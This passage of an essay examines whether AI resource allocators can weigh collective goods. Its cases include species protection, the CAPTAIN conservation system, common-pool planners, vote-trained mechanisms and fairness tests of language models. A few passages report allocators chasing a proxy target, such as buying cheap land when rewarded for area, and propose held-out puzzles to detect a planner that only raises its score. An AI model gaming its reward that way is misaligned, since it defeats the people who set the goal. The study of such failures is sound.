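With the original numbers, the sum favours cash. Gyekye's theory probably favours the hall if taking part in one's own culture is a basic need, since most residents can already meet that need and 10 euros will hardly meet any other. If the need is only for some kind of company, the speakers can meet it in the majority language, so the case for the hall is weak. Metz's theory gives the council a reason to help the speakers form relationships, but a mixed community centre might do this as well.

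The theories diverge further if 100 residents cannot afford heating. Leo XIV's concern for the most vulnerable and Gyekye's list of needs both give their heating priority over the hall. A utilitarian allocator would also help them if heating produced more welfare per euro. Metz's theory supports both projects as acts of solidarity but provides no rate for trading one against the other.

If the hall admits only speakers, a Confucian council might ask for open evenings so that the hall contributes to town life. Under Leo XIV's principle of subsidiarity, the council would be more reluctant to impose conditions on how the speakers run the hall. Metz would object to a hall where members learned ill will towards their neighbours, even if it brought the speakers much closer together.

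The theories disagree less about the case where the speakers' descendants switch to the majority language over sixty years and nobody regrets it. Gyekye's shared needs can all be met in the new language. On Metz's theory, nobody has failed to honour anyone. Leo XIV defends the right of peoples to preserve their identity, but nobody prevented these people from doing so. A Confucian might think the town's life had become blander, which is a reason to regret the change but hardly a reason to reverse it. To call the loss bad in itself, the council would need something like Joe's view of his country, or the further premise that Taylor's argument lacked. The council could also count the ancestors as members of the community, who might mind even if no living person does.

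## Can an AI allocator count the good of species and ecosystems?

The town's allocator already has a reason to restore the river, because the flood protection is worth more to residents than the work costs. But some residents would want the river restored even if no house were at risk. They could have different reasons for this, and the system would have to count something different for each one.

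Suppose the last 40 voles of a rare species live on the riverbank. Mink that escaped from a fur farm are eating them, so the restoration plan includes killing 200 mink.

- If nature matters for people, the voles count only as far as residents enjoy them or depend on them. The formula still has one term for each of the 20,000 residents.
- If individual animals matter for their own sake, each vole and each mink needs a term, and the 200 deaths count heavily against the plan.
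- If wholes such as species and ecosystems matter, the formula needs a term G for the survival of the vole species or the health of the river. The mink affect the score only through G.

Ecological holism is the belief that wholes, such as species and ecosystems, have value of their own. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott recalled in 1998 that he had tried to separate it as sharply as he could from concern for animals, because people routinely confused the loss of species with the suffering of individual creatures.

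Counting animals is a fairly small change to the formula. Regan (2011) argues in *The Case for Animal Rights* that animals, like people, have biological, psychological and social interests, and that their lives go better or worse depending on how well their preferences are satisfied. Regan thinks animals have rights, so he would not just add up their welfare. But a utilitarian such as Peter Singer can add it up, and the result is an ordinary welfarist sum with more individuals in it. Singer counts only creatures that have experiences. Sagoff reports in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* that Singer thinks a tree needs water only in the sense that a car needs oil, and on that view the river has no interests to count either.

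### Nature as a precondition of human life

The political theorist Breena Holland gives nature special importance because of what it does for people. She calls the environment's ecological functioning a "meta-capability" because every capability on Martha Nussbaum's list depends on it. Nobody can be healthy, play or take part in politics without breathable air and drinkable water.

Ingrid Robeyns, in *Critiques and Debates*, agrees about the dependence but objects to the word, because an ecosystem is not itself a freedom that a person has. She would call it a precondition of human well-being, and one of very few that are both absolutely necessary and irreplaceable.

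On either description, a programmer should require every plan to maintain a minimum level of ecological health. If clean water were only one item in a weighted sum, the system could trade all of it for enough bus trips, even though people would die without it. The minimum prevents that trade, but it does little to protect the voles, because the water would probably be just as clean without them.

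The forester Leopold (1949), in *The Land Ethic*, doubted that more than 5 percent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin had any economic use. He observed that when people love a species that has no such use, they invent one. For example, ornithologists who wanted to save songbirds had produced shaky evidence that insects would eat people up if the birds disappeared.

A welfarist can avoid such inventions by counting the residents' wish that the voles survive, whether or not the voles are useful to them. The voles' claim then depends on how many residents have heard of them. Leopold also argued, more cautiously, that nobody knows which species the useful ones depend on. That is a good reason to keep species whose role is unclear, but it gets weaker as ecologists learn more about a particular vole.

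### Leopold's land ethic

Leopold himself held that the voles are entitled to continue existing because they belong to the same community as people do. He wanted to extend the moral community to soils, waters, plants and animals, and to make each human a "plain member and citizen" of it. He wrote that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the ...", and wrong when it tends otherwise.

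Callicott's *The land ethic* offers a philosophical basis for counting the good of species and ecosystems. Darwin thought that morality began as feelings that held small groups together, and that it spread as families joined into tribes and tribes into nations. Callicott argues that these feelings can spread again, because ecology shows that people also live in a community with other species. Sympathy alone is not enough for a land ethic, because a river has no feelings to share. But people also have feelings toward a society as a whole, such as patriotism, and Callicott thinks a land ethic can grow from these.

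This explains how people could come to care about an ecosystem as such. It does less to show that they should, since people have attached patriotic feelings to some terrible causes, and someone can feel nothing for the river without being mistaken about ecology.

A change in ecology also poses a problem for the land ethic. When Leopold wrote, ecologists expected nature to settle into a balance, but they now put much more emphasis on fires, floods and other disturbances. Callicott therefore suggests revising the rule to say that people should disturb the biotic community only at normal scales of time and space. Extinction is natural, for example, but its present rate is far above normal.

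The revised rule would change what G measures. The system would compare the size and frequency of disturbances, such as floods, with those the river had before people straightened it, whereas a system aiming to keep the river exactly as it is would try to prevent every flood. Somebody would still have to choose which period to compare with, and there may be no obvious choice for a river that has run past a town for 800 years.

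### The charge of environmental fascism

An allocator that maximised G alone would spend the whole million euros on the river and nothing on heating for residents who cannot afford it. If the town's sewage were the main threat to the river, the allocator might pay people to move away. William Aiken objected that the land ethic would even make it a duty to eliminate 90 percent of the human population, and Regan called it "environmental fascism" because it would sacrifice individuals to the good of the whole.

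Callicott answers that the land ethic adds to our existing duties without cancelling any. Just as a citizen of a republic still has duties to their family, a member of the biotic community still has to respect human rights. He proposes two rules for when duties conflict. The first is that duties to closer and older communities come before duties to newer and more distant ones, so people usually come before the land. The second is that a stronger interest can reverse that order, just as a parent should not buy luxuries for their own children while other children in the town lack food.

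Callicott applies the rules to logging that threatened the spotted owl in the American Northwest. A critic, Gary Varner, had argued that if human communities come first, a voter must side with the 10,000 loggers who would lose their jobs. Callicott replies that the owl faced extinction, while money could compensate the loggers for their losses. If the choice had been between the trees and the loggers' lives, the loggers would have come first.

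The reply answers Aiken's objection about mass killing, but it gives less protection to important interests that are less vital than life itself, such as a home or a trade. Callicott's rules compare the strength of interests but not the number of people who have them, so it is unclear whether 10,000 lost livelihoods count for more than ten. A programmer would also need a way to measure the strength of a species' interest in surviving, and Callicott uses the word "interests" only for lack of a better one.

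Hassan (2021), in *Inherit the Wasteland*, reports a further objection from Y. S. Lo that such replies save the land ethic by borrowing ideas foreign to holism. If the theory relies on human rights to protect people, it is no longer purely holist. A council can accept that because it does not need a pure theory. But the objection matters in practice, because a measure of ecological health will not protect anybody's rights unless the programmer adds those protections separately.

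Hassan also distinguishes the charge from fascism in the historical sense, because holism does not imply a cult of race and nation. Critics reasonably fear a state that overrides fundamental rights for the sake of the environment. He argues that people who care only about humans may also end up with such a state, because the longer they put off cutting emissions, the harsher the measures that human survival will require. *Callicottian Land Ethic’s Morally Conservative and Totalitarian Implications* (2025) is more critical, arguing that Callicott's version still shows too little concern for human rights and that Roberta Millstein's reading of Leopold, on which individuals matter alongside the whole, is preferable.

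### How AI systems choose which places to protect

Conservation planners must decide which places to protect with a limited budget, which is a simpler question than the one philosophers face. Suppose a council can buy two of three sites along a river.

| Site | Species living there |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 5, 6 |

A system that ranks the sites one at a time buys A and B, because they have the most species. This saves four species, because B's three are already protected once the council owns A. A system that compares pairs of sites buys A and C and saves all six.

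This target is not holistic, even though the value of a site depends on which others the council buys, because it is still a total with one point for each species saved. The score would also be six if the species lived in six separate zoos, which would hardly be a biotic community in Leopold's sense. People can also want a high count for different reasons, such as valuing species for themselves or hoping to find medicines in them.

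Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, built a system called CAPTAIN that uses reinforcement learning to choose which areas to protect. It trains on simulated landscapes, where species spread and die back as the climate changes and people disturb their habitats. At each step, it can protect some squares of a grid. It was usually rewarded for losing as few species as possible within a budget.

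CAPTAIN protected 26 percent more species than random choices did when it received a full survey at every step, 24.9 percent more with the kind of error-prone sightings that volunteers collect, and 20 percent more with a single perfect survey at the start. In one simulation, the squares it chose contained more species in total than any of 10,000 random selections, although some were not among the richest squares. It had learned to choose squares that added species the others lacked.

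The choice of target mattered more than the quality of the data. When the researchers rewarded CAPTAIN for protecting as much area as possible, it bought the cheapest land. It protected 27.6 percent more squares than random choice did, but lost 13.6 percent more species. When it protected species according to their commercial value, it reduced losses by only 10.9 percent, which supports Leopold's complaint about economic motives.

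Silvestro and colleagues also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, then the most widely used planning software, using data on 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The goal was to protect at least a tenth of each species' range. CAPTAIN achieved this for every species in 68 percent of its runs, and Marxan in at most 2 percent. The comparison somewhat favoured CAPTAIN, because Marxan normally looks for the cheapest way to meet a target but here had to work within a fixed budget.

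Two papers from November 2026 extend the system. In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) used data on 583 marine species around New Zealand. Their model projected that 72 species would become endangered or critically endangered without protection. Protecting 1,000 squares at a time cut the projected number to 9, and protecting 50 at a time cut it to 5, with the same total area and learning method. A newer learning method did no better on this measure but took about a third of the computing time.

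Training the system on the worst quarter of outcomes, as a cautious planner might want, made no useful difference, because the simulated disturbances were so mild that ten different draws produced the same result. The experiment therefore did not test the plans against the kind of climate disaster that most worries conservationists. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

### Putting a weight on extinction

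Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, gave CAPTAIN several aims at once. It now chooses land to restore, and its reward has the same shape as the council's formula with a term for G:

R = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × budget

The carbon term measures how much of the carbon lost to human disturbance the land regains, and the budget term rewards low costs. The biodiversity term depends on the share of each species' population that lives on restored land, weighted by how close the species is to extinction. This weighting is a kind of prioritarianism for species, with a weight of 1 for a species of least concern and 64 for a critically endangered one.

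They ran the system on nearly 3,800 species of trees and shrubs in South America's Atlantic Forest, restoring about 30 percent of the area each time.

| Aim, besides low cost | Carbon gained (tonnes per hectare) | Species found only outside restored land |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 69–70 | 42–55 |
| Carbon and biodiversity equally | 54–59 | 3–16 |
| Biodiversity only | 30–37 | 2–8 |

Giving biodiversity equal weight reduced the carbon benefit by about a fifth and brought most of the missing species into restored areas. In simulations, giving biodiversity just a quarter of carbon's weight lowered the extinction risk of more than 70 percent of species, compared with 30 percent when the system ignored biodiversity. These results suggest that a council unsure how much weight to give nature could start with a small one and give up little else.

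The forest results are predictions based partly on guesses. The researchers drew growth rates and sensitivity to disturbance at random, and estimated missing extinction risks from the pattern among other species. When they repeated the biodiversity plan with new draws, the chosen areas overlapped by 74 percent, compared with 94 percent for the carbon plan, so it is less certain where rare species need help than where trees will grow.

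Other allocators for nature use much cruder measures. In *VORTEX* (2025), a simulated agency sends 100 ranger patrols a week to 400 areas of a national park. The basic reward is 0.9 for a secure area and 0.1 for one at risk from poachers, regardless of how many animals it holds.

### Paying for nature

Silvestro and colleagues also used CAPTAIN to calculate how large payments for nature would have to be. A restoration project can sell one carbon credit for each tonne it captures, but this rewards fast-growing forest on cheap land. In Colombia, a project can also sell one biodiversity credit per hectare, regardless of how many species benefit. Paying by area is risky, because when CAPTAIN was rewarded for area, it bought cheap land and lost more species than random choices would have.

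They instead imagined a credit for each species that moves from a threatened category to a safe one, and set prices so that the carbon-only plan broke even. Without biodiversity credits, the plan that gave biodiversity a small weight lost 10 percent. Once a biodiversity credit was worth as much as a carbon credit, in the simulation's arbitrary units, that plan made a profit of more than 10 percent.

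Paying by species can also miss improvements. If restoration moved the town's voles from critically endangered to vulnerable, the project would earn nothing, because both categories count as threatened. A landowner might reasonably spend the money on a species closer to leaving the threatened categories.

Leopold had a deeper worry, that the effects of payment might not last once it ended. In 1933 the public offered Wisconsin farmers labour and machinery if they would protect their soil for five years. Many accepted, but afterwards they kept only the practices that made them money. He concluded that landowners needed a sense of obligation. Credits that depend on results might address his worry, because they could keep paying for as long as the species survives, but only if somebody keeps buying them.

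### Legal persons and the people who speak for them

Law can also give nature a place in decisions. In March 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with its own rights and duties, as it had already done for the forest of Te Urewera. In Peru, an association of Kukama women won legal personhood for the Marañón River in 2024. By 2022, 39 countries had some kind of law on the rights of nature. A bill submitted to New Zealand's parliament in February 2026 would make whales legal persons.

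Legal personhood allows someone to go to court on a river's behalf. It does not settle whether the river can do well or badly. Companies are also legal persons, and philosophers still disagree about whether a company has any welfare. The river's rights would act as limits on what an allocator may choose, in addition to any weight the river has in the allocator's formula.

A person still has to decide what is good for the river. The American judge William O. Douglas argued in a 1972 dissent that people with a meaningful relationship to a river should be able to speak for it, including a fisherman, a canoeist and a logger. *Another End of the World's Do Trees Have Rights?* (2025) calls it presumptuous, and even dangerous, to suppose that a logger could speak for all the life in a valley. The objection to the logger is strong, because he gains if the decision favours logging.

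But excluding everyone with an interest would go too far. The Kukama people fish in the Marañón River, travel on it and hold it sacred, and they know it better than a neutral official would. New Zealand appoints two people to act for the Whanganui River, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in it and the other by the Crown. Two representatives with different backgrounds can at least check each other.

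In the town, the choice becomes harder if a wall would give the same flood protection for 240,000 euros, while restoring the river costs 300,000. The council could then give the remaining 60,000 euros to residents, 3 euros each, but the voles would die out. An allocator that counts only people builds the wall, unless the voles are worth 3 euros to the average resident. One with a term for the species restores the river if the voles' survival adds more than 60,000 to the score. Callicott's rules also favour restoring the river, since the survival of a species is a stronger interest than 3 euros. They would probably still put heating for the 100 residents who cannot afford it ahead of the river, because those residents' health is at stake and they belong to the closer community.

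An AI system could help whoever speaks for the river by forecasting which species would survive under each plan. Quintero Ossa and colleagues likewise intend their system to advise the people who make the decision. Suppose the anglers want more trout, the canoeists want to keep the deep water behind the weir, an ecologist wants the weir removed, and all claim to speak for the river. A forecast that the voles would drown behind the weir is evidence against the canoeists' claim. The council would still have to judge how much 40 voles matter. The forecast could also be wrong, and Leopold thought people might never fully understand how such a community works.

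## What do AI allocators do in experiments?

People, unlike trees, change their behaviour when an allocator gives more money to the next valley, and they can ruin the resource being shared. Researchers have studied this problem with paid volunteers and simulated players. They have also tested how language models divide resources when they have no formula to maximise.

### Four players and a common pool

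The game in which a planner shares a common pool among four players first appeared in the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, give the final version. The pool starts with 200 units and can never hold more. In each round the planner divides some or all of it among the players. Each player keeps part of their share as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40 percent. If R is the pool, eᵢ is what player i receives and cᵢ is what player i returns, the pool in the next round is

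R′ = min(200, R − Σeᵢ + 1.4 × Σcᵢ)

The growth factor appears as 1.4 in the preprint and 0.4 in the journal version, but the game is the same. The game stops early if the pool runs out.

Suppose the planner gives each player 50. If all four return about 36 and keep 14, the pool recovers to 200, and they can repeat this indefinitely. A player who keeps all 50 earns more than three times as much, but the pool then recovers only to 150, so under equal sharing everyone receives 37.5 in the next round. The free rider gains about 36 in the first round and loses 12.5 in the next. The other three players also lose 12.5 each, without having gained anything in the first round.

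Sharing in proportion to what each player returned removes this temptation but creates a trap. A player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, so has nothing to return, and never gets back into the game. Koster and colleagues compared the two rules and a mixture of them, using the formula

eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σc

where the c's are the amounts returned in the previous round. Sharing is equal when w is 1, proportional when w is 0, and mixed when w is 0.5.

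To build the AI planner, the researchers recorded several hundred games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train the planner on these simulated players, rewarding it for the total that all players kept over all rounds. Finally, 160 groups of four people played for money, 40 groups under each rule. Games could last up to 40 rounds, though the players did not know this.

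| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Total earnings under the planner were about 150 percent higher than under proportional sharing, the best of the other three rules. The equal and mixed rules had low Gini coefficients mainly because most of their games collapsed and left everyone with little. The planner kept all four players in the game to the end only slightly more often than the mixed rule did, and the average number of active players did not differ reliably between the two.

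The planner shared almost equally when the pool was full, but when the pool was low it favoured the players who returned most. If a player returned nothing, the planner usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. The planner's games that lasted to the end were more equal when earnings were higher, although nobody had rewarded it for equality. Under proportional sharing, higher earnings went with more inequality.

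### Why maximising the sum preserved the pool

The planner was rewarded only for what individual players kept, and it still preserved the commons. Players can keep more in total if the pool lasts. From a full pool, the four players can together keep about 57 units a round without shrinking it, or nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds, compared with 200 if they take everything at once.

The pool mattered only as a source of earnings, and anything left in it at the end was lost. By the planner's measure, the best plan would have been to empty the pool in the last round if everyone had known which round that was, or in the first round if returns had shrunk by a tenth instead of growing. If the pool were a forest, someone who valued the forest for its own sake would object to both plans.

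But many real disputes over fisheries and pastures are like the game Koster and colleagues ran. Conservation already maximizes the sum of individual benefits, and the difficulty is getting people to cooperate. In these cases, a good sharing rule would help a council more than a theory of collective goods would.

Koster and colleagues also gave players no way to talk, vote or make agreements, because they wanted to know what a planner could achieve alone. Communities usually solve this problem by organising themselves to manage the resource they share, a process the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. The results therefore do not show that a planner would do better than a community that can organise itself.

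### A simpler rule that players liked better

The planner's policy was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a rule that imitated its main feature. They kept the formula above but let w depend on the size of the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. It falls to about 0.32 at 190 units, about 0.10 at 180, and almost zero at 150. The rule therefore rewards contributions until the pool has nearly recovered, then again gives everyone a share large enough to be useful.

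In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI planner, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then trained a new planner on all the games they had collected and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Players earned more in total under the new planner, but again less equally. They still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. They would also rather have played under that rule again.

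The instructions may explain part of that preference. Players under the simple rule read how it would treat them, while players under the AI planner read only that it aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether players preferred the simple rule itself or preferred knowing what the rule was. The difference may not matter much to a council, because it can publish a formula with one exponent, but publishing the weights of a neural network would not be useful.

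The planner kept its advantage as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new planner and fell under proportional sharing. All participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States.

### A rule trained to win votes

An earlier experiment rewarded its allocator for winning votes instead of raising earnings. In Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, one of four players received 10 coins a round and the other three received the same smaller or equal amount, between 2 and 10. Each player put some coins into a fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a rule paid the fund back out. The study compared three principles:

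- strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share of the fund
- libertarian: each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in
- liberal egalitarian: payments depend on what fraction of their own coins each player put in

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, and the three poor players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Principle | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
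|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each principle had a drawback when 756 people played under it. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule, but it left the players as unequal as they had started. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poor players learned to put in more but rich players did not, perhaps because the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5, as the table shows.

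The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how people played and voted, then trained an AI system to design a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. In the main test, 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and under one of the three principles, then voted on which to use in a final round played for more money. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian principle, 60.8 percent against the libertarian and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian. When the players started most unequally, with 10 coins against 2, the AI's rule won 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian principle, which was not reliably different from an even split.

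The AI's winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, also compares this rule with human designers, 61 former players who practised sharing out the fund for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Of the 244 new players who tried both, 63.3 percent preferred the AI's rule.

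Votes are a broader target than earnings, because people can vote based on anything they care about. An allocator trained on real residents' votes could learn that many of them want the minority language to survive, even if no measure of their income or satisfaction reflects that wish. The coin game could not show this, because players had nothing at stake except coins and how the rule divided them.

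A majority can also neglect a minority. *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review of this kind of research, warns that a simple majority rule may override people with legitimate minority views, and that training on votes leaves out deliberation and institutions. Koster and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced the imitations of people with simulated players who only maximised their own earnings. The resulting rule paid mainly the three poor players and neglected the rich one. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing coins and everyone was worse off, so 57.2 percent of voters preferred the original rule. The rich player had some protection because the fund depended on that player's 10 coins. The 800 speakers in the town have no comparable leverage over the other 19,200 residents, who would each get 10 euros by voting for cash instead of the hall.

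### Planners in networks

Real commons overlap, as when a farmer shares a well with one neighbour and a pasture with another. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) simulates this with 50 individuals in a network, each at the centre of a small pool that includes their direct neighbours. Those who cooperate contribute to their own pool and their neighbours' pools. Each pool grows by half, up to a limit, and a planner shares it out. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, and anyone whose resources fall too low cannot cooperate.

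The simple rules failed much as they had with people. Equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero. Proportional sharing kept about half the population cooperating but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The researchers rewarded their planner based on the population's average resources. In networks where a few individuals have many connections, the planner brought cooperation close to 100 percent within 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

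They also wrote two simpler rules based on what the planner did. The rule for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours depends on how many resources there are. The rule for uneven networks depends on how well connected each individual is. It protects poorly connected individuals from poverty, rewards contributions from those in the middle, and stops the best connected from accumulating too much.

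This is weaker evidence than the four-player game, because no people took part and the simulated individuals follow a fixed formula for copying one another. The planner also failed in all eight training runs when it had to learn alone, but succeeded in seven of eight when it began by imitating a set of rules. One of those rules, taken from Koster and colleagues' common-pool study, was based on the size of the pool.

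The planner took account of who was connected to whom, which a table with one row per resident would leave out. But connections counted only because they affected resources, so a network of close neighbours and a network of near strangers would have scored the same if their average resources were equal.

### Language models that hand out work

Reinforcement learning planners pursue whatever their designers reward. Nobody writes an allocation formula for a chatbot, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its choices. In the Social Welfare Function benchmark, Shi and colleagues had each model assign a series of questions to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. They scored the results as

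score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

Here the Gini coefficient measures inequality in the number of tasks each recipient got, and the return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by their cost. To do well, a model had to combine some equality with some efficiency.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far goes next | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
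| Most efficient recipients only | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice. All 20 scored below the rule in the first row, which gives each task to whoever has had the fewest and breaks ties by efficiency. GPT-5-High came last and Gemini 2.5 Pro second to last, even though both were among the highest-rated chatbots in public voting at the time.

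The table does not fit well with Shi and colleagues' description of most of the models as strongly utilitarian. Every model shared tasks less equally than random choice would have, yet the most efficient model achieved a return of only 69.46, against 122.19 in the second row. A model committed to maximising output would have done much better. One cause was that some highly rated chatbots relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on how well the recipients then performed. The set-up may also have contributed, because each model could see only its last three turns, while the simple rules used running totals.

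The models' priorities were also easy to shift. When the researchers made DeepSeek-V3 explain each choice in a single sentence, its equality score dropped from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal sharing, or threatening penalties for inequality, raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency. A council could not assume that a model would behave as it did in a test if the wording of its instructions changed.

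The number of tasks received was a poor measure of welfare because the recipients were programs with no evident interest in having more work. Even for people, it would not have shown whether they wanted the work or included anything they shared.

### Are the models fair in the way people are?

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 the same division problems that people had solved in a 2007 study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. One problem has three people, three goods and 5 units of money.

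| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number and Person 2 also gets the money, everyone ends up with 45 and nothing goes to waste. In the human study, people chose this division in 55.1 percent of answers. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never proposed it.

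Across the problems, people often chose to make everyone equally well off, even when that was somewhat less efficient. The models more often chose divisions that wasted nothing, or in which nobody would rather have someone else's share (no envy). Equality and lack of envy are both ideas of fairness, but they can conflict. In the equal division above, Person 3 has 45 but would have 50 with Person 1's share.

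This could be a difference in values or a failure of arithmetic. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, a method that rarely finds an equal division. When the researchers offered a menu of complete divisions instead, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time on every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked it too. Those two models apparently could recognise an equal division as fair but not construct one. The other two models almost never picked the equal division, even from the menu.

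*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested three models of the same generation on tens of thousands of random problems. When asked for a fair division, the models reached 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total welfare. But they reached only 17 to 36 percent on a fairness scale where 100 percent means that any envy would vanish if the envied person gave up one item. An ordinary algorithm that maximises the Nash product reached 100 percent on that scale and 86 percent of the highest total welfare, only 6 to 8 percentage points less than the models.

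Cookson and colleagues also varied the scenario, describing the goods sometimes as machines for company teams and sometimes as heirlooms for siblings whose parent had died. This made little difference to how the models divided the goods. A family might care whether the dinner table stays where they all meet, whoever owns it, but the prompts gave only a brief description and numbers for how much each person valued each item, so it was reasonable for the models to treat the table like a machine.

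### Tests of newer models

Both of those studies used models that are now obsolete. Two 2026 studies of newer models weaken the claim that language models are simply utilitarian.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) put models in the position of someone receiving a share and compared their judgements with those of 150 people who saw the same cases. In one case, four pirates divide a treasure that the respondent values at 236 dollars. The respondent gets a trophy and a jacket worth 73 dollars, more than a quarter of the total, but does not know how the others divided the rest. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, gave the same answer as the matching person 61 percent of the time. Phi-4, a much smaller and older model, did so 67 percent of the time.

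The models kept to freedom from envy more strictly than people did. They readily accepted swaps that made both sides better off, but almost never accepted one that helped another pirate at their own expense, whereas people sometimes did. If such models represented residents in talks about the town budget, the majority might never offer to give up 10 euros each for the speakers' hall.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models, in 19 configurations, to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients were alike except that one had harmed their own health, for example by drinking heavily. In an earlier study with the same cases, 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed their own health. Models with extended reasoning did so only 9.4 percent of the time, and those without it 24.7 percent. Most chose at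 random instead.

The models and people rated the drinker about equally responsible for the behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. They differed on whether responsibility should affect treatment. The models rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that models favour high totals. Both patients would benefit equally, so a lottery does not lower expected welfare, and a utilitarian has no reason to object to it. The human answers are harder to interpret because the questions did not distinguish between possible reasons. People may have thought that the drinker deserved less, or that people who depend on a limited supply of organs owe it to one another to look after their health, which would be a judgement about the common good.

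### How to test for an irreducible good

None of these experiments tested an irreducibly social good, one that exists only in shared practices and understandings. The common pool came closest because the players all depended on it, but its only value was the money they could take out. The other studies involved coins, votes about coins, simulated resources, tasks, goods or a kidney, and every measure of fairness compared what individuals received.

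A proper test needs two outcomes in which each person is equally well off but a shared practice survives in only one. Researchers could give a language model a written case that forecasts welfare of 20 for each of eight residents in both outcomes, with the local language surviving in the first and dying out in the second. The sum, minimum and product of welfare are the same in both, so a model that chose on welfare alone should pick each outcome about half the time. Researchers would then gradually raise everyone's welfare in the second outcome. A model that gave the language a fixed weight of 10 would score the first outcome at 170. It would still choose that outcome when the second offered 21 each (168), but not 22 each (176). The switching point would show how much of everyone's welfare the model would give up to preserve the language.

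The experiment would need two controls. In one, the outcomes would differ in something trivial, such as the colour of the buses, to check whether the model was just choosing the more appealing description. In the other, half the cases would state that the forecasts already include every effect on every person, including people not yet born. If a model favoured the language only when this statement was missing, it would be using the language as a stand-in for benefits the forecasts might have missed. Asking people the same questions would show whether the models' answers were unusual.

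Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so a second experiment should use a practice that people have made themselves. Groups of eight strangers could meet every week for several months and solve puzzles using signs they invent together. Newcomers would then replace the original members one by one, so the signs would survive only if members taught them. An allocator would divide each group's budget between cash and teaching sessions. The researchers could train one planner to maximise the sum of individual benefits, and another to maximise that sum plus a measure of the signs' health. That measure could be whether an old member and a newcomer can use the signs to solve a new puzzle. The researchers should keep some puzzles out of the training to detect a planner that had only learned to raise the score.

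The researchers would choose how much weight the second planner put on the signs, so it would not be surprising if that planner protected the signs. The useful results would be how much each member gave up, and whether people who had tried both planners preferred the one that cost them money.

The hardest part would be making the members equally well off in both outcomes. The researchers could ask each person, with real money at stake, how much cash they would accept in place of the teaching sessions, and pay them that amount. But someone who thinks the signs ought to survive might name a high price out of principle, which would overstate how much the loss harms them personally. Indifference would also be hard to interpret, since people who would let a few months' worth of signs disappear might still fight to preserve the language their grandparents spoke.

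## Do systems in real use serve communities or only individuals?

The AI allocators that affect the most people are in public services and social media feeds, and nearly all of them score people or posts one at a time. But some researchers have proposed sending help to whole schools or neighbourhoods, and some platforms have tried to rank posts in ways that improve how people get along.

### How institutions ration without a formula

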